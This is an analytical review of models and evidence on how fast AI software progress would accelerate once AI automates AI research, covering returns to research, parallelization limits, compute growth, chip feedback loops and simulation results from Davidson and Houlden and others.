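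The stepping-on-toes exponent, λ, allows for some duplicated work but sets no limit on how many researchers can be useful. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. With an accurate simulation of the production line, they could test many changes at once.

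Trammell calls the tools for using many researchers together "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little from past data about where the technology's limit lies.

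Adding researchers and chips speeds up AI research only so far, partly because experiments and training runs contain long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips let a developer run more chains side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips would make each chain finish sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate and learn from each other's results. Automated researchers could be much better at this than people, because they can share code and experiment logs instantly and need no training when they join. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

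In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, a loop that would have run away still does, without delay. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, progress still runs away, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate of software, perhaps permanently, but that rate does not keep rising.

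This last outcome falls between a runaway and a temporary speed-up. Progress would be slower at first than in the base case, but could overtake it. If automation tripled the pace of software progress and the pace stayed there, the first year would bring three years of normal progress. That is about the same as in the base case, where the pace starts at eight times the old one and then falls. After two years, the total would be six years of normal progress, compared with 4.1 in the base case.

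Trammell's cases all concern loops that would keep accelerating without a limit on parallel work. If r is already below 1, a limit makes the speed-up smaller and shorter. Suppose a developer has 1,024 times as much labour but can use only 100 times as much, and each doubling of software raises that limit by about 41% (half a doubling). With the other base-case inputs unchanged, progress would start at 4 times the old pace instead of 8. It would return to the old pace after about nine months, when software had gained 1.7 OOMs of S (0.9 of training efficiency), little more than a third of the base-case total. But if the one-time improvement in coordination were large enough, the limit might not restrict progress until most of the speed-up was over.

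Nobody knows where the limit is, but Trammell proposes a way to look for it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. They would measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time and find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. They could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how far that point moves.

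Trammell notes that the losses from working in parallel are hard to separate from the growing difficulty of the problem. A larger group makes more progress in the same time, so it also meets harder problems. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same level of efficiency would largely avoid this, because every group would then have made the same progress. However, NanoGPT experiments are short and cheap, so even a clear result might overstate how many agents could work together on a frontier model, where a single test can take weeks.

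## How likely returns below the threshold are, and what simulations then show

Most of the worked cases so far set the returns to research, r, at 0.6, which makes the speed-up fade. Nobody can observe the true value until AI systems have taken over the research, so researchers estimate it from history by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

### What past research suggests

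Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates of this kind in 2025 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of r, which Chan and colleagues rely on, range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them extend below 1. An earlier estimate for computer chess was about 0.8.

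Part of the uncertainty comes from how Ho and Whitfill measured research labour. They used the number of publications in each field as a proxy, but many of the ideas used in language models came from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out the researchers who developed those ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that this distorts the estimate of r only if labour in the neighbouring fields grew at a different rate, and that the error could be in either direction.

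A bigger problem is that the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to people came from having more chips to experiment on. Ho and Whitfill's second method allows for this, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the field rose about threefold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight in research, roughly its share of research spending. Total effort then grew slightly faster than training efficiency, which implies returns of 0.96. But if compute stops growing after full automation, only labour's third of the weight still counts, and returns fall to 0.32. The same correction cuts the estimates of 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

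These figures are weaker evidence for a speed-up that fades than they seem, because they count doublings of training efficiency. At the working rate of two doublings of software level S for each doubling of training efficiency, they give an r between 0.6 and 1.3. The weight of compute matters just as much. If it is a half, as in the base case, the same estimates give an r between 1.0 and 1.9. A modest disagreement about how much compute contributes to research can therefore move r across the threshold.

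### Gains that depended on growing compute

The historical estimates may also be too high because some algorithms help only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the sources of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain, compared with a widely used estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole period.

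Much of the difference appears only when models get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, and two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Researchers switched to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In small-scale comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 8 to 29 times as efficient as the LSTM, depending on the performance required. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, its advantage is several hundredfold.

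So the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as developers bought more chips, without another idea of the same importance. An estimate of r that credits this growing advantage to researchers is too high for a company whose compute is fixed. The measured rate of progress also depends on which old model is used as the baseline. In one of their examples, a series of ever-larger modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

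The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than any leading language model, so the figures for large scales are extrapolations. The figures also stop at 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two interpretations of the result. In an extreme case, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so even excellent researchers would eventually stop making progress with a fixed stock of chips. Alternatively, developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they knew they would have more compute every year. A company whose compute had stopped growing would look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, the past would be a poor guide to r at fixed compute. No one has tested which interpretation is right.

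### How Davidson and Houlden arrive at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for all these problems. They start with computer vision, the best-measured case, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments to this figure to get their median estimate for r just after full automation.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
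|---|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 | Historical data from Epoch AI |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 | Small experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 | A slower estimate of progress in image recognition, with efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every 9 |
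| Researchers use up easy improvements before full automation | 1.2 | An assumed distance to effective limits |

The adjustments that rest on judgement alone are large enough to decide whether r ends up above or below the threshold. Without the increase for improvements made after the main training run, the final r would be about 0.8. The evidence for the first adjustment leaves the final r almost as uncertain, since a factor of 1.7 would give 1.0 and a factor of 2.5 would give 1.5. The adjustment for larger hardware, which addresses a problem Gundlach and colleagues later studied, has some data behind it, but it applies a ratio of two estimates for image recognition to language models.

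Davidson and Houlden also estimate r by counting only improvements that make models cheaper to run, which avoids guessing how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. This gives an r between 1 and 2, and they conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even on this narrow measure. But this estimate omits the last three adjustments in the table, all of which lower r. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

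Davidson and Houlden's simulations vary r from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of the median, with each doubling in that range equally likely. This gives r about a 42% chance of starting below 1. When it does, it is as likely to be below 0.63 as above it, so the base case's 0.6 is a typical value for a speed-up that fades from the start. In Tadepalli's simulations, the median is 0.99, so r is about equally likely to start on either side of the threshold.

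### Whether today's feedback would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use present-day data to ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a doubling of training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points in past data.

They assume that training efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of effort has produced one doubling of efficiency. For the feedback to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or add roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI now makes them four times as productive, each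 point added about 9%. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, and the overall strength of the feedback, which has the same threshold as r, is about 0.56.

That is close to the base case's 0.6, but the 0.56 is for a company where people still do much of the research, and it averages over a period in which AI became more useful with almost every release. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. Chan and colleagues, citing this calculation, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

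The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. If the true productivity gain were twofold instead of fourfold, the feedback would be half as strong, at 0.28. But one of the estimates they collect has training efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, and using that rate with the fourfold productivity gain would raise the result to 1.2, above the threshold. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In that case, each doubling of effort would be producing less progress than the calculation assumes.

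Even feedback above the threshold could be brief, because AI may speed up some parts of model development and not others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves it, the total compute needed can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the first process and stalls once the other accounts for most of the compute.

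A test from July 2026 shows how such a spurt could end. Cunningham and other researchers paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT and compared the results with human work, which they estimated cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on each run. This suggests that additional automated labour soon adds little, at least on a small program that many people had already optimised. More capable models might get further before they stall.

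Shortages of data, or of compute for training or running models, might also end an acceleration. Whitfill and Cunningham list both in their note for METR, but they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The evidence is compatible with values of r from about 0.3 to well above 1, and it doesn't strongly favor either side of the threshold.

### How far software is from its limits

If r starts above 1, how long it stays there depends on how far software is from its effective limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that distance at full automation as 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency, or 12 to 32 OOMs of S. They describe this as 6 to 16 years of progress, because the effective compute used in training has been growing about tenfold a year. That growth comes from more computing power as well as better software, so software improvements alone, at their old pace,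 would take roughly twice as long to cover the same distance.

The estimate has two parts, divided at the efficiency of human learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations and that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10²⁸. If the two perform equally well, the AI system learns 4 OOMs less efficiently than a person. Because both numbers are rough, Davidson and Houlden widen this to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

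For the distance from human learning to the limits, they list ways in which a machine could learn better than a brain and guess a range for each:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study of relevant material only | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
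| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of the variation between people, combined | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these give 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Only the first item comes with a calculation. It takes the rule that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter and applies it to the connections in a human brain, which may not follow that rule.

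The rest are little more than informed guesses, and nothing in the argument shows why the gain from better teaching material should be at most 300 times rather than 3,000. Against the high end, Davidson and Houlden note that the largest historical gain they know of is about 2 OOMs over three years, for matching GPT-2. They call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". It matters most for a runaway, which might reach the limits.

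### A path that starts above the threshold

Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software, reaching zero when software can improve no further. After half of the possible doublings, r is half its starting value. They say that this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop early, if most of the remaining improvements need huge experiments, or hold up until the last order of magnitude.

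After each doubling of S, the simulation uses the current r to calculate how long the next doubling will take, then lowers r. The following table shows these steps for the simulation's median inputs: an initial speed-up (f) of 8, a parallel-labour exponent (p) of 0.3, an r of 1.2, and limits 11 OOMs of training efficiency away. With two doublings of S for each doubling of training efficiency, the limits are 73 doublings of S away, so r falls by about 0.016 with each doubling of S.

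| Doublings of S so far | Time since full automation | r | Length of the next doubling | Pace, compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 8 times |
| 1 | 11 days | 1.18 | 11.0 days | 8.3 times |
| 2 | 22 days | 1.17 | 10.7 days | 8.6 times |
| 12 | 4 months | 1.00 | 9.0 days | 10.2 times |
| 24 | 8 months | 0.81 | 11.5 days | 7.9 times |
| 33 | 12 months | 0.66 | 22 days | 4.1 times |
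| 43 | 27 months | 0.49 | 101 days | 0.9 times |

Progress accelerates for only four months, and its pace rises by barely a quarter. After eight months software improves slightly more slowly than at the start, and after a little over two years it returns to the old pace. By then S has gained 12.9 OOMs (6.5 of training efficiency), equal to nearly eleven years of normal software progress.

The median case therefore starts as a runaway and ends as a temporary speed-up. Under this rule, if r starts at r₀, it reaches 1 after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to its limits. For a starting value of 1.2, that is a sixth of the way. Even from 3.6, the top of the range, r drops below 1 with more than a quarter of the distance still to go. After that, the mathematics of a fading speed-up applies, except that the pace fades faster than it would with a constant r, because r keeps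 falling.

Davidson and Houlden also plot a run in which r starts at 0.6 and the other inputs keep their median values. Progress in this run slows from the first doubling. They give no figures for it, so the ones here come from repeating their steps. Software advances by just under three years of normal progress in the first year, compared with 3.1 years in the base case, where r is constant. The total progress before the old pace returns falls more, from 4.5 to about 3.7 OOMs of S (from 2.3 to 1.9 of training efficiency), and the speed-up lasts a little over a year instead of a year and a half. Effective limits matter little in the first year because a fading speed-up doesn't bring software far towards them.

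### What the full simulation shows

Davidson and Houlden then run the model many times, each time drawing all four inputs at random from their ranges. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, which turns uncertainty about the inputs into probabilities for the results:

| Overall AI progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
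| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise trusting at most one significant figure. In the runs they compare with their model variants, the one-year figures are 56% and 17%. These figures refer to overall progress, so three years of progress in one year means six years of software progress, or 24 doublings of S.

These percentages mix runaways with speed-ups that fade, so they don't suit someone who believes that r is below 1. The growth law gives the initial speed-up, f, needed for six years of software progress in the first year. In the next table, p is 0.3 and r is constant. The last column gives the chance that f is large enough if it lies between 2 and 32, as Davidson and Houlden assume.

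| r | Initial speed-up needed for three years of overall progress in one | Chance that f is that large |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 times | 60% |
| 0.9 | 8 times | 50% |
| 0.8 | 12 times | 36% |
| 0.7 | 21 times | 15% |
| 0.6 | 48 times | None |
| 0.4 | about 1,400 times | None |

If r is only slightly below the threshold, three years of progress in one year is still about as likely as not. The chance drops quickly as r falls further, because the speed-up has to last for 24 doublings and progress slows with each one. The base case brings only a year and a half of overall progress in its first year, and it would have to start six times as fast to bring three.

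A lower p makes the pace fade more slowly for the same r. At p = 0.15, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, an initial speed-up of 15 would be enough even if r were 0.6. Taking their whole range for p into account, the chance at r = 0.6 is about 5%.

The chance of three years of overall progress in one year is about one in six when averaged over all the values of r below 1 in their range, with p at 0.3. Cases that start below the threshold therefore contribute only about 7 of the 57 percentage points, and cases that start above it contribute the rest. The headline result of "probably" three years in one thus depends mostly on r being above 1. If r were certain to be below 1, three years of progress in one would be unlikely, but one to two years would not be.

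Ten years of progress in one year is practically impossible below the threshold. It takes 80 doublings of S, which even at r = 1 requires software to improve at 20 times its old pace for the whole year. Effective limits must also be at least ten years of progress away. In a large part of Davidson and Houlden's range they are closer than that, so even a runaway would fall short. Thirty years of progress in one year would need training efficiency to improve by 30 orders of magnitude, far more than Davidson and Houlden think is possible without a completely new kind of AI.

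### Other models and forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives research judgement a larger role. It defines research effort as the number of experiments a developer can run multiplied by "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments. Better software produces models with better taste, which then improve the software further. Progress sustains itself through taste alone if taste improves faster than software improvements get harder to find, a condition that resembles r above 1.

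With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, better judgement is enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of runs. Many of the other runs still reach superintelligence quickly, and the median run takes five years to get there from the full automation of coding. These results show that a developer can make a lot of progress without crossing the threshold, but they don't show what software could do alone, because the model includes growing compute.

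Forecasters who use no explicit model give fairly low probabilities of a large acceleration. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent forecasting record. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the survey as evidence that experts disagree about the effects of automated research.

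Their answers moved closer together, to 20.5% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters, when they had to suppose that AI already beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. This suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about how soon AI would be that good. But in a scenario closer to full automation, where a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

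Someone could give this question a low probability and still expect a substantial temporary speed-up. In the base case, software makes about 4.1 years of normal progress in two years. If compute kept growing at its old rate and did not speed up the research, the two together would bring about three years of overall progress in that time, half of the six years the question requires. With an initial speed-up of 8, r would have to be about 0.9 to reach six years. The two-year period must also end before 2029, so anyone who expected full automation later than about 2027 would have had to answer no, whatever they thought about r.

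The survey is small, and METR warns that some of its averages are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It also dates from August 2025, more than a year before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, so the forecasters could not take that into account.

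## What happens when compute keeps growing

In the calculations so far, the developer stops adding chips on the day AI takes over its research. A real company would have more reason to buy chips after full automation than before, because chips would then run its researchers as well as its experiments. In the base case, doubling the chips also doubles the number of AI researchers and speeds up software progress by 52%, compared with 23% for doubling the workforce alone.

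Customers want more chips too. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Chips that a company ordered before automation would also keep arriving afterwards.

### How fast compute is growing

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). The leading developers have grown faster. *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (Epoch AI) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

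Chip sales suggest that growth in AI computing power is slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at that rate too, and its doubling time will lengthen from seven months towards nine.

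A few companies can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require the whole industry's capital spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

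JPMorgan forecasts that AI capital spending will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 but almost stop growing by early 2028, according to the Chinese news report *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis has cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, which EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes partly to tighter financing and delayed data centres. However, a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

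Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the stock of compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then levels off, and a dollar keeps buying about 30% more compute each year. If no chips are retired, the stock still doubles in the first year of flat spending, then grows by about two-thirds in the second and half in the third.

### The pace at which software settles

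Ord writes AI labour as compute multiplied by software efficiency, or L ∝ C × S in the notation used here. He treats compute as constant because software would grow much faster in the explosive cases he studies. This assumption becomes less accurate as a speed-up fades. In the base case, software at first doubles every 11 days, so compute doubling every seven months hardly matters, but it matters a great deal once software is back to doubling every three months.

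If L ∝ C × S goes into Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, research input becomes proportional to C × S^α. Compute enters once through the researchers it runs, with weight α, and once through experiments, with weight 1 − α, and the two weights add up to one. The percentage growth rate of software, g_S, is then

g_S ∝ C^λ × S^(−δ)

Each doubling of compute multiplies the pace by 2^λ, which is 1.52 in the base case. Each doubling of software multiplies it by 2^(−δ), or 0.87. When software is improving quickly, its own doublings far outnumber those of compute and the pace falls. If the pace falls far enough, the growth of compute makes up for the growing difficulty of the work, and the pace stops changing. This happens when λg_C = δg_S, where g_C is the growth rate of compute, so software settles at

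g_S = (λ/δ) × g_C

With λ at 0.6 and δ at 0.2, software settles at a pace of three doublings for each doubling of compute. The labour jump and the initial speed-up affect how far software advances as it slows to that pace, but not the pace itself.

If compute doubles every seven months (1.7 times a year), software progress slows from eight times its old pace to about 1.3 times and stays there. That is about 5.1 doublings of S a year, compared with 4 before. Progress would fall back to the old pace only if compute doubled less often than once every nine months (4/3 doublings, or 2.5-fold growth, a year). Chip sales happen to be growing at almost exactly that rate now.

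The equation also gives the path towards the settled pace. With steadily growing compute, the fixed-compute solution becomes

S^δ = 1 + δg₁ × (e^(λg_C t) − 1) / (λg_C)

The table applies it to the base case. Progress is measured in years of normal software progress. None of these figures appear in a published simulation.

| Compute doubles every | Settled pace, compared with the old pace | Progress in the first year | Progress in five years | Time until the old pace returns |
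|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (fixed compute) | None, the pace keeps falling | 3.1 years | 5.7 years | 19 months |
| 12 months | 0.75 times | 3.4 years | 7.8 years | 37 months |
| 9 months | The same | 3.5 years | 8.6 years | Never quite |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.6 years | 9.7 years | Never |
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 3.7 years | 10.5 years | Never |

Growing compute adds little to software progress in the first year, because new chips take time to accumulate. It matters more for overall progress, since extra compute also improves AI directly. If compute contributes half of normal progress and keeps growing at its old rate, the first year produces about 2.3 years of overall progress, compared with 1.5 years when compute is fixed.

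If compute doubles every seven months, software progress over five years is 70% greater than with fixed compute. By then S has risen by 11.7 orders of magnitude (5.8 in training efficiency), close to the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the effective limits on software. "Never" in the table therefore means not before software approaches those limits.

If full automation arrived just as spending levelled off, the stock of chips would grow more and more slowly, as in the example above. The speed-up would last about two and a half years, longer than with fixed compute. By the time the old pace returned, S would have risen by 6.3 OOMs (3.2 OOMs of training efficiency).

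### How firm the settled pace is

The calculation assumes that the developer's compute grows at the same rate as the world's, that the developer always splits its chips between AI researchers and experiments in the same proportions, and that the AI workforce benefits from better software immediately. It also requires r to be below 1. If r is 1 or higher, δ is zero or negative and progress doesn't settle at a steady pace.

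Below the threshold, the result depends heavily on r. With p still at 0.3 and r at 0.8, software settles at 8 doublings per doubling of compute, so compute could take two years to double without software falling back to its old pace. If r is 0.4, software settles at only 1.3 doublings, and compute would have to double every four months to keep software at its old pace, which is faster than even OpenAI's compute has doubled. If compute keeps doubling every seven months, as it does now, software stays above its old pace only if r is above about 0.54.

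A shortage of compute for experiments would lower the settled pace further. More chips raise the limit on progress, but better software makes the workforce grow faster than the number of chips, so extra labour gradually stops helping. If labour can't fully replace compute (ρ below zero), the ratio eventually falls from λ/δ (3) to λ/β (1.2). Compute that doubles every seven months would then sustain about 2.1 doublings of S a year, half the old pace.

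On the other hand, a given growth in chips may support faster growth in AI labour. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the base case would settle at about 5.4 doublings of S a year instead of 4.1. But some of the extra growth in capacity may come from better software for running models, which S already includes.

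The old pace is also a demanding standard for the base case. Without automation, and with staff and compute growing as fast as OpenAI's did between 2022 and 2025, the base-case equation settles at only 1.9 doublings of S a year, less than half the old pace. Either software progress was going to slow anyway, in which case automation adds more than it appears to in the table, or the difficulty of finding improvements rises more slowly than the base case assumes. If the old pace was sustainable with those inputs, r would be about 1.3, and progress would accelerate. The base-case value of 0.6 is therefore a pessimistic reading of OpenAI's recent history.

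### When AI also designs and builds the chips

The settled pace rests on the assumption that compute grows independently of AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two more feedback loops that would make compute growth depend on AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the resulting better chips run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, robots build the factories, and the additional chips run AI systems that design better robots.

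In the simplest account, the returns of the two loops add together. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research labour produces 0.6 doublings of software and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. The AI workforce is proportional to compute times S, so it doubles 1.1 times. The whole system is then above the threshold, even though neither loop would be on its own.

The chip technology loop could plausibly contribute much more than that. Davidson and colleagues start from historical data showing that each doubling of all the inputs to chip research doubled computing power per dollar about five times. They reduce this figure to 3 because labour is only part of the input, double it to 6 because more compute also allows more capable models, and then lower it to perhaps 4 because researchers have used up the easier improvements. They expect the figure to stay comfortably above 1 even if they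 lower it again because some experts think current chip designs are approaching their limits.

For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns are at least 1 even without better robot technology. Scarce raw materials could lower returns, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

| Feedback loops in operation | Chance that progress accelerates |
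|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

These are rough judgements that exclude human obstacles such as regulation. Someone who already believes that the software loop is too weak can still use them. Progress accelerates with software alone in 50 of every 100 cases. Adding chip technology raises this to 75, which includes half of the 50 cases where software alone falls short. Adding chip production as well raises that half to 40 of the 50.

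The loops are not independent, though, because all of them are weaker if extra intelligence helps little with research. If they were independent, the chance that software or chip technology would accelerate progress on its own would be about 83%, already higher than the 75% that Davidson and colleagues give for the two combined.

### Feedback through the economy

Better AI can also increase the supply of chips by bringing in revenue to buy them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed several large deals for compute in April. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback loop alongside the technological ones. In the model, research in each sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth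 becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

Under the settled-pace formula, a little economic feedback would keep the pace in the base case from settling. Software in that case doubles three times for each doubling of compute, so the pace would never settle if three doublings of software led to one more doubling of compute, through better chip designs or higher revenue. The simple sum of returns gives a higher threshold, two doublings of compute for every three of software, because it leaves out the extra experiments that new chips make possible. However, part of the recent growth in compute already came from AI revenue, so adding this feedback on top of a seven-month doubling time would count some of it twice.

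The condition in the 2026 model depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in each area of technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Automating tasks in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating tasks in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware. In one simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else makes output infinite within six years.

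The 13% figure is so low partly because it rests on the assumption that plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work. The same assumption removes the ceiling in the base case. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti object that the tasks only people can do would hold back the rest, so each extra AI worker would add less and the extra growth would trail off. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. They note that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

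### Weeks for software, years for factories

Hardware takes longer to improve than software, which can improve within weeks. A chip factory can also start making a new design within weeks, but at the growth rates of early 2025, making as many chips as were already in use would have taken about a year. New factories take years to build. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, because chip designers learn much of their craft from each other and test their ideas in physical experiments, and to automate chip production last, because it needs advanced robots.

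Software would therefore make most of its early gains before AI-designed chips arrived in large numbers. In the base case with a seven-month doubling time for compute, software progress slows from 8 times the old pace to about 2.2 times within a year. Even if AI began designing chips on the first day, its designs would only be starting to make up much of the chip stock by then. Factories built by robots would come later, after the 19 months the speed-up lasts with fixed compute. Progress could slow for a year or more and then accelerate again as the hardware loops took effect, so a fading software speed-up would be weak evidence that the fastest progress was over.

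## Why a temporary speed-up matters for safety and governance

Even a speed-up that fades within 19 months could matter a great deal, because it could produce systems that are better than any human expert at AI research. Davidson and Houlden begin their simulations with systems that already match top human experts in all parts of AI research, so further progress goes beyond that level. How far beyond depends on how much capability an order of magnitude of software progress adds, and there are only rough guesses about that.

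### From orders of magnitude to capabilities

Davidson and Houlden cite one such guess, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A million-fold increase in effective compute might let a developer run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. A developer that started with 30,000 expert-level systems at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between each system and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

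The base case brings much less than a million-fold increase in effective compute, which is 6 OOMs. With a fixed stock of chips, effective compute grows only as fast as training efficiency, which gains 2.3 OOMs before the old pace returns. If the benefits are proportional to the number of OOMs, the developer gets about 13 times as many copies, each 1.7 times as fast. The developer would then have 400,000 systems at 50 times human speed, each about as far above the top expert as the top expert is above a median one. About 250,000 of them would exist by the end of the first year. Mistakenly using the base case's 4.5 OOMs of software level S in this conversion would give 180 times as many copies instead of 13.

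Davidson and Houlden note that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3, an early reasoning model. The first year of the base case brings a year and a half of overall progress, or about half of one of those steps.

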